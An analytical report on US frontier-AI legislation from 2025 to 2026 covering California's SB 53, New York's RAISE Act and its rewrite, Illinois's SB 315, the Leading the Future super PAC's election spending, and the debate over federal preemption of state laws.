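The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill and adds a revenue condition, so it does even less to answer his objection about dangerous models from small developers. Its much lighter duties are a more plausible reason for his change of mind than its scope.

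### Who took a position in 2025

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support. It wrote to the committee that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety disclosures. It also praised the exemption for smaller companies, which it thought were less likely to build powerful models. The bill required relatively little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. But the law made those commitments enforceable against it, while requiring little of smaller competitors.

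Several small companies were also among the supporters, including Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant.

OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, but neither OpenAI nor Meta is listed as a registered opponent in either house's analysis. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. Both companies may have left the public argument to their trade associations, as some members seem to have done in 2024, but their absence from the lists of opponents doesn't prove it.

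The trade associations stayed opposed and objected to the exemption itself. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", because a small company could build a dangerous model. They repeated the argument in September, after the threshold had risen to $500 million, citing DeepSeek and the working group's warning against size tests. They did not mention that the group had made an exception for tests that protect young companies.

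A risk test would probably have been worse for startups, since it could apply to a cheap model with dangerous abilities. It would have been better for large companies whose models seemed harmless. The associations were fairly open about this in their July letter, which urged Wiener to focus on risk "so as to not capture all big foundational models". Their position here was close to the opposite of the startup groups' case against SB 1047.

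Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued in one letter both that safety protocols would place a heavy administrative burden on startups and that the bill might miss smaller models that posed real risks. The group also criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the July text had no cost test. It may have been thinking of an earlier draft, of SB 1047, or of the revenue condition that the committee was about to add.

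The associations had also objected to the Attorney General's power to revise the definition, whistleblower protection for contractors, overlapping definitions of risk and a separate transparency report for each model. The September text removed or softened all four. The associations thanked Wiener for the changes but kept their formal position of "oppose unless amended". They asked for further changes, including at least 60 days to correct violations before a fine.

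### Did the startup groups drop their opposition?

Neither the Assembly's September analysis nor the Senate's lists Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator as a registered opponent. Also absent are Engine, the National Venture Capital Association, NetChoice and the AI Alliance, all of which had fought SB 1047. This is a striking change from the founders' letter and the veto campaign of 2024. But the lists record only formal positions, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update theirs. The lists also don't show who took part in the private negotiations.

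These groups probably stayed out of the formal debate because SB 53 gave them much less to oppose. It had no perjury penalty, no duty to shut models down, no ban on releasing risky models and no liability for other people's modifications, and its main duties did not apply to small companies. If so, their absence supports the view that their concern about startups in 2024 was sincere.

Andreessen Horowitz still opposed regulating the development of AI and wanted Congress to write any rules for developers. No revenue threshold could meet either objection, because even a bill that covered only Google would be a state law regulating development.

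OpenAI opposed SB 53 by arguing that federal rules would be better. Anthropic, which supported the bill, agreed but did not want to wait for them. To limit conflicting rules, the bill stops cities and counties from passing their own laws on frontier models, and lets the state's Office of Emergency Services recognise federal rules that are at least as strict. Wiener told the September hearing that he too would prefer a single federal standard, but that Congress "has never passed even a basic data privacy law".

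## New York's RAISE Act: from a spending test to California's revenue test

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The bill, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, classified developers by their spending on training compute, so it could cover a laboratory with rich investors and no sales. Venture investors and open-source groups campaigned against it, largely on behalf of startups. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on replacing nearly all of the bill with the text of SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold.

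### One name, three texts

A New York governor can sign a bill after agreeing on changes with its sponsors, and the legislature then passes those changes in a second bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains this procedure, known as chapter amendments. The act Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 was therefore the June bill, although she and the legislature had already agreed to rewrite it.

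This made descriptions of the law confusing for a few weeks. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) summarised the spending test in the signed text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) gave the lower penalties Hochul had announced, but noted that the enacted text did not yet include her revisions.

| | Passed 12 June 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 | Amendment signed 27 March 2026 |
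|---|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models | Same text, with an agreement to replace it | Some duties for anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; all duties if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| Distilled models | Included above $5 million of compute | Same text | No separate rule |
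| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Same text; $1 million and $3 million agreed | $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers only |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life |

The June text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which works out to 19 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates Hochul's signature on the amendment to 27 March. If both dates are right, the original act was nominally in force for about a week before the amendment moved its effective date to 1 January 2027.

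### The spending test and the distillation clause

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), imposed duties on any "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Accredited universities were exempt when doing academic research.

A model counted as a frontier model if its developer either trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, as in SB 1047, or distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

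Distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can pass on much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the cost. The bill's definition also required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a startup's use of a large model's answers to build a narrow tool for sorting insurance claims would probably not have counted as distillation.

The $100 million total made no difference to a company that trained its models from scratch, because a single frontier model already cost more than that. It mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled. At the $5 million minimum, such a company would have needed about twenty of them before it had any duties. The distillation clause would therefore have mainly affected companies that were already large developers, whose smaller commercial models would have needed the same safety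 precautions as their biggest ones if distilled for more than $5 million. It would have done less about cheap foreign imitators than it might seem.

Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and let the attorney general see a fuller version on request. It had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon.

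The bill had been stricter when Gounardes introduced it in March. That version, which the New York State Senate also publishes, required annual outside audits and protected whistleblowers. It also required a company about to train its first frontier model to publish a safety protocol before starting. The legislature removed all three provisions before passing the bill. It also narrowed "compute cost" from the compute used in training a model to the compute used in its final training run, so failed runs and experiments no longer counted.

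One change made before passage raised the maximum penalties for smaller developers and lowered them for larger ones. The March bill capped penalties at 5% of what a developer had spent on compute for its frontier models, and 15% for later violations. A later version replaced the percentages with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The two methods give the same maximums at $200 million in compute spending. The maximum first penalty rose from $5 million to $10 million for a company that had just crossed the $100 million line, and fell from $100 million to $10 million for one that had spent $2 billion.

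### The investors' letter

On 29 May 2025, about 30 New York investors wrote to the leaders of both houses. Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) printed the letter with a list of its signatories. Ten were from the venture firm Union Square Ventures, including its co-founder Fred Wilson. Ron Conway of SV Angel and the founders of the eyewear company Warby Parker also signed. Tech:NYC, the trade association for the city's technology companies, is not on the list.

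The investors objected mainly to the audits. They argued that there were too few qualified AI auditors, so a mandate would delay new products and give an unproven industry power over them, favouring "established, large corporations over nimble, growing startups". They also said that audits and liability would make it nearly impossible for individuals and small teams to release open-source models.

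The investors did not mention the $100 million test in their letter or claim that any company they had backed would meet it, though they cited more than 2,000 AI startups in the city. Only large developers had to hire an auditor, so the shortage of auditors would not have delayed those startups' products.

The version that passed two weeks later had no audit requirement. The letter may have contributed to the change, but Bores was also hearing from AI companies. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said he had sent early drafts to the leading ones and that some had engaged in detail. He contrasted them with "venture capital groups in California" that he said had offered no real edits and then spent money to kill the bill.

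### The American Innovators Network

Those California firms worked through a new coalition, the American Innovators Network, which City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* described as an alliance of early-stage AI startups and venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. By August, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a lobbying drive for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

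Transformer found in state disclosure records that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One of them, J Strategies, promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting local supporters and organising petitions. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook advertisements offered viewers a form letter to send to the governor.

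The network's first memo opposed three bills, including the RAISE Act. It warned that teachers, students and people who help victims of domestic violence might face legal trouble for using AI. None of these people could have been a large developer under the RAISE Act. The warning may have been about the other two bills, one of which dealt with ethical and transparent AI more generally, but a reader could easily have missed that.

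Not all startups agreed with the network. Transformer lists startups and investors among the bill's supporters, along with labour groups and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

### Would lifetime spending have caught startups?

The American Innovators Network's central claim, made on its campaign site *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, was that the $100 million test gave startups no protection. It argued that the test counted costs "over the entire life of a company", including all the research behind a model, so "every startup will eventually be covered".

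The network was right that the total had no time limit, so a company's spending in 2025 would still have counted in 2035. But it was wrong that research counted, since the bill included only final training runs. It also left out that those runs had to produce frontier models.

Take a laboratory that spends $30 million a year on compute. After four years it has spent $120 million, which is more than the threshold. To test the network's claim as generously as possible, assume that every dollar goes into final training runs, and use the rough price of $140 million for 10^26 FLOP:

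- One year's budget buys $30 million ÷ $140 million × 10^26 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute threshold.
- A single run costing $100 million would take the laboratory's whole compute budget for three years and four months.
- A single run of 10^26 FLOP would take it for four years and eight months.

A laboratory that trained one model a year would therefore never have trained a frontier model, and none of its spending would have counted, whether it had spent $120 million or, after ten years, $300 million. More efficient training would have made the $100 million condition harder to meet, although the network also claimed that it would bring in smaller companies.

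The distillation clause was the only way steady spending could have added up to more than $100 million. It did not require the larger model to belong to the same developer. If the laboratory spent $10 million of its $30 million budget each year on the final run of a model distilled from another company's frontier model, each distilled model would count as a frontier model, and the total would pass $100 million in the eleventh year. If it spent the whole budget this way, the total would pass $100 million in the fourth year.

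So the network's claim was false for nearly every startup but correct for a company that did little except distil frontier models on a large scale. Such a company might also have struggled to tell whether the bill covered it, since developers often do not publish how much compute they used. The March version was broader than the one the network asked Hochul to veto. It would have covered more of these companies because it set no minimum cost for each distilled model and did not limit the count to final runs.

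### The AI Alliance and open-weight models

In its June 2025 letter, the AI Alliance, an association for open AI development that IBM and Meta launched, argued that startups would suffer because larger developers would stop releasing open models. This argument did not depend on the act covering startups. The AI Alliance added that providers of free models might forbid New York companies to use them, leaving those companies to pay for alternatives or work with outdated technology.

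The argument had some merit, because the June text defined release broadly enough to include publishing a model's weights, and it banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had posed much the same problem for open-weight developers.

The New York bill was somewhat more lenient toward developers of open models. If another person used a model to cause harm, the developer was responsible only if its own actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and a better design or better security could have prevented it. The Alliance called these concepts untested. American courts routinely use the first two in injury cases but have had little occasion to apply them to open models.

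After the bill passed, the Alliance campaigned for a veto. It wrote on its campaign page that the act imposed duties on developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model. It left out that a company also had to reach $100 million in total spending, which made the bill appear to cover companies with one-twentieth of the required spending.

On the same page, the AI Alliance complained that the bill would penalise "well-resourced U.S. AI developers" while excluding smaller foreign ones. At the time, the American Innovators Network was telling New Yorkers that the bill treated startups like Big Tech. The description from the Alliance, which speaks for large developers as well as small ones, was closer to the bill's text. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions had spent between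 $17,000 and $25,000 in a month on advertisements against the bill, which may have reached more than two million people.

### What Alphabet and Meta did

The American Innovators Network warned in its memo that the bills would consolidate the power of "big tech". But Alphabet and Meta were lobbying in Albany too, and concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). State filings show that a handful of the largest companies had increased their spending on AI policy since 2023, and that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025)).

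Companies that lobby on a bill do not always oppose it, and Anthropic had supported SB 53. But NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, trade groups representing large technology companies, publicly asked Hochul for a veto. Gounardes' office claimed that the bill had survived "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). As the bill's sponsor, Gounardes had reason to choose a large number, and the claim includes no breakdown. If it is roughly right, the startup coalition's contracts and advertisements were a small part of the money spent.

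### Hochul's rewrite

The legislature sent the bill to Hochul in December, after SB 53 had become law. She returned it with the whole text crossed out and a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 in its place, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Axios also reported that both AI companies and startups had been urging her to bring the bill closer to California's law. At the time, the super PAC Leading the Future was running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress.

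Hochul justified the changes in her approval message by writing that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That is a fair criticism of "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", which the June text left courts to interpret, but it is a weak reason for changing the threshold, since $100 million in compute spending is no vaguer than $500 million in revenue.

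The sponsors at first refused such a weakening, and then bargained for changes to the California text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists what they won:

- Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, including when they only reasonably believe that one has occurred. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days.
- A large developer's safety framework must describe "in detail" how it handles risks. California's law asks how a developer approaches them.
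- A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law and can write rules. California gave no agency such broad powers.

They did not get back the spending test or the ban on releasing unsafe models. Route Fifty pointed out that a revenue test can miss Chinese developers, which tend to earn less, and well-funded laboratories with few sales. Transformer had named Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's company, as an example of a laboratory that only a spending test would fully cover.

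The final penalties of $1 million and $3 million are a tenth of those in the June text. At the rough price used above, the smaller penalty fell from $10 million, about 7% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, to $1 million, or 0.7%. For a company that only just counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What startups gained, and what the largest firms gained

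The table compares the June text with the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), for four hypothetical developers. The third row assumes that the price of compute has fallen to about half the figure used above.

| Developer | June 2025 text | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $30 million a year on compute, trains one model a year from scratch | No duties | No duties |
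| Trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for $280 million, has no sales | All duties, penalties up to $10 million and $30 million | Basic duties, no set penalty |
| Trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for $90 million, has $50 million in revenue | No duties | Basic duties, no set penalty |
| Trains many frontier models, has $20 billion in revenue | All duties, penalties up to $10 million and $30 million | All duties, penalties up to $1 million and $3 million |

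Ordinary startups gained nothing directly, because neither version of the act imposed duties on them. They gained indirectly, because once the release ban was gone, Meta and other large developers no longer had their strongest reason to keep future open models out of New York. The AI Alliance had argued for this benefit.

Among young companies, the laboratory in the second row benefits most, with hundreds of millions of dollars from investors and revenue below $500 million. It does not need to produce a safety framework or risk summaries. It still has to publish a few facts about each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not face penalties because the clause that lets the attorney general sue for them covers only large frontier developers.

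The developer in the third row is worse off. SB 1047 and the June text both exempted a company whose run passed 10^26 FLOP but cost less than $100 million. The amended law has no cost condition, so as computing gets cheaper, its basic duties will apply to smaller and smaller companies. Startup advocates had complained about this weakness of fixed compute thresholds since 2024, and it returned when New York adopted the text that startups had urged Hochul to copy. This may not matter much, because the basic duties are light.

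The largest firms gained more. They may now release a model regardless of the risk they find, as long as they publish a summary of the assessment and follow their own framework. Their maximum penalties fell by 90%, and the law no longer requires test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A distilled model is covered only if its own training passes 10^26 FLOP, which exempts many of their cheaper products from the release requirements. They also have until January 2027 to comply. San Francisco Public Press noted that the delay left California's law the only one of its kind in force for at least nine more months.

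The amended law is stricter than the June text in one respect, because it covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, as California's does, while the June text started at 100. New York also added a few burdens that California has not. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every two years or pay $1,000 for each day they fail to. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of at least 50%. A private laboratory could therefore have to identify its main venture investors to the state, which Alphabet and Meta do not have to do.

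The law also requires large frontier developers, but not smaller ones, to pay for the office that oversees them. Hochul announced that companies would start registering in November 2026, and the state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the law, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If five companies split that amount equally, each would pay about $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation.

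The office may require further reports and publications from developers, but the compute and revenue thresholds are in the statute, so only the legislature can change them. A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would bring back independent audits, conducted by state-licensed auditors, and might limit AI companies' computing power (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

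## Leading the Future: venture money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, while startup groups were asking Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a fund to influence who would write the next AI laws. The fund announced a budget of $100 million for the 2026 elections. Its other main backer was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. A super PAC may not give money to a candidate's campaign or plan its advertising with one. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the filings.

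### What the network wanted

According to Fortune (2025), the network promised at its launch to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits, along with the politicians who support them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes its main demand as a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules.

Leading the Future passes money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Late in the campaign it gained a sister committee, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy ads and does not have to name its donors.

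Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose spokesman Josh Vlasto also co-leads Leading the Future. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour rules the industry opposes, and giving to possible allies in both parties.

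### Who paid for it

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which collects the FEC filings, shows that the main committee had raised $75.54 million by 31 March 2026.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each | $50 million | 66% |
| Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | $25 million | 33% |
| Perplexity, an AI search startup | $100,000 | 0.1% |
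| Everyone else | About $440,000 | 0.6% |

About 99% of the money came from OpenAI's president, his wife and the two founders of a firm that owns a stake in OpenAI. Startups provided at most about 0.7%, and that assumes every dollar in the last row came from them. This doesn't prove that they disagreed with the network, because young companies rarely have cash to spare for politics.

The sums had not changed by October, when Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) attributed the $50 million to Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm. Ron Conway, a venture investor who had signed the New York investors' letter against the RAISE Act, gave $500,000 to Think Big, according to the news site NOTUS.

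In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). That is nearly twice what the main committee had reported in its filings, and the difference may include pledges and money held by the nonprofit. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), relaying Sledge's analysis).

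### Why Alex Bores was the first target

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to take the seat.

According to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), the network had opposed Bores's original bill and accepted the rewritten one, but still called his views extreme. Vlasto also presented Bores as a competitor's candidate, saying that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to elect him.

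The district was a strange choice if the aim was to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress, because Bores's main opponent, Assemblyman Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act. Lasher also supported a pause on building data centres. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, the rival network supporting Bores, said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too".

The spending makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that such spending is partly meant to send a signal. In his account, Leading the Future wanted politicians to know that it would target them if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Kovacevich was not speaking as a critic of the industry, since his own group had asked Hochul to veto the act.

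### What each side spent

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favour AI safety rules spent about $19 million to support him. Public First spent roughly $13 million to $15 million of that, depending on the count. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million.

Public First, like its rival, has both super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Carson said the operation had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave it $20 million. By October, Anthropic had given Public First Action at least $40 million, according to Reuters.

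Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for election campaigns, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own to the network. A donation that covers a group's other work can free the rest of its money for elections, which weakens the restriction. In July, for example, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win Republicans over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

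One of the largest frontier developers funded much of one side, and the president and investors of another funded the opposing side, so the contest was not between startups and incumbents.

### Who won the primary?

Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future could claim to have helped defeat the architect of a state AI law. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result among the network's first victories in a competitive election. But the winner, Lasher, also had the support of Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. According to Rogelberg, he was expected to win anyway.

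Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, argued that the attack advertisements had helped Bores. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so Calvin had an interest in this interpretation. Bores also had $19 million of support that he might never have attracted without the advertisements, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of that support.

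Public First did not get what it wanted either. Kovacevich thought it had hoped to show that a champion of AI regulation could win with its help.

The $8 million seems to have done very little to change policy, because both front-runners supported the RAISE Act. The spending may still have frightened other legislators, but that is hard to observe. In the same week, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, won the nomination for his Utah Senate race.

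### OpenAI's two positions

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In 2026 it first supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After its employees objected, it withdrew that support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. OpenAI suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and SB 53 could set the standard for a federal law, an approach that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, calls "reverse federalism" (Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

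Over the same months, Leading the Future was using $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife to elect members of Congress who would override state AI laws. One candidate it backed, Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, had said he supported a federal law to block states from regulating AI.

On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group spoke for the company, and criticised astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

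Transformer reported evidence that complicates this account. Lehane had advised on setting up the network. People who work on AI policy believed he had also picked Vlasto to co-lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote to Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that Lehane was not currently involved.

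Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman's money. The FEC filings list the Brockmans as donors but not OpenAI, which supports the company's claim about the super PAC. The filings can't confirm the claim for Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. Days after OpenAI's statement, the nonprofit admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

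The two policy positions also conflict less than they appear to, since a company can endorse state laws as a model for Congress and still want the resulting federal law to replace them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that both positions reflect a wish to influence the drafting, wherever it happens. OpenAI would differ from the super PAC if it opposed a federal law that displaced the states' rules without imposing equivalent duties, but endorsing SB 315 did not commit it either way.

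In September, Brockman withdrew a pledge to give another $25 million, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. It quotes a message obtained by the *New York Times* in which he told colleagues that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the campaign, according to a tracker cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives larger totals, with at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. The Public First figure comes from the group itself and may include spending the tracker leaves out.

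Leading the Future won a larger share of its races than Public First. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided, while Public First won 10 of 17. But the comparison overstates Leading the Future's success, because it spent heavily on safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that they had spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending on the Bores race alone.

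The network did badly in competitive races. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. Republicans did badly generally that night, so these defeats alone are weak evidence about the politics of AI policy.

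Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who championed Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with help from Public First.

Some of the candidates Leading the Future helped do not share its views. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails".

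### How far the network changed its line

The clearest change came in mid-2026, when Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act and Build American AI endorsed SB 315, which the Illinois legislature had already passed. In 2025 the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Transformer links the change to OpenAI's own shift and to the growing distance between OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz's other group, the American Innovators Network, had opposed both bills.

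The network endorsed Hochul's version of the RAISE Act, which had eased the duties of the largest developers and changed nothing directly for ordinary startups. The endorsement is therefore better evidence of what the large developers could accept than of what startups needed. It also did not end the campaign for preemption. Reuters reported in October that Build American AI had been running advertisements for a national standard in place of state rules.

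By the end of the campaign, the network had lost some of its support. Conway said through a spokesman in mid-October that he would not donate again. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank and plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

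After the vote, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A federal law overriding state laws would also need 60 votes, so the network's allies in Congress are better placed to block new federal duties than to pass the preemption it was founded to win.

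## Illinois and Congress: the revenue line and federal preemption

By 2026 the frontier AI laws of California and New York put almost no duties on ordinary startups, but Andreessen Horowitz still wanted Congress to preempt those laws. Supporters of a single federal rule continued to argue on behalf of startups, now on the grounds that small companies cannot keep up with fifty sets of state rules.

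### Attempts to stop the state laws

A 2025 budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium had no size test, so it would have helped Google as much as a five-person company, and it would not have replaced state safety duties with federal ones. A week after the vote, Wiener added the main developer duties to SB 53.

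President Trump then turned to Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a group of lawyers solely to contest state AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from any state whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous". In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. The order could not void a statute without a court's help, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed it. But pressure on the states may have had some effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems with a narrower one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

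Utah is a better test of what the administration objected to. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP and reserved its heaviest duties for those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. Since the bill imposed very little on small companies, the administration was evidently objecting to state frontier laws in general, regardless of their thresholds.

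Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap for federal legislation proposes a short disclosure requirement for base models in exchange for federal preemption. The requirement would presumably apply to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not to a startup that fine-tunes other companies' models. A startup that trains its own models can't tell whether it would be covered, because the roadmap exempts "less powerful" models without setting a numerical threshold. The largest developers would no longer be subject to SB 53's central requirement, the safety framework, and would face no federal equivalent. Most startups were never subject to that requirement, so their main gain would be protection from future state laws.

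The usual argument for a single federal rule is the cost of complying with many state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption. Few of the 131 laws concern frontier models, so the count is a stronger argument against state rules on the use of AI, and Andreessen Horowitz would leave those rules to the states.

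### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an independent audit every year. California had dropped audits from SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's legislature had removed them from the RAISE Act before passing it.

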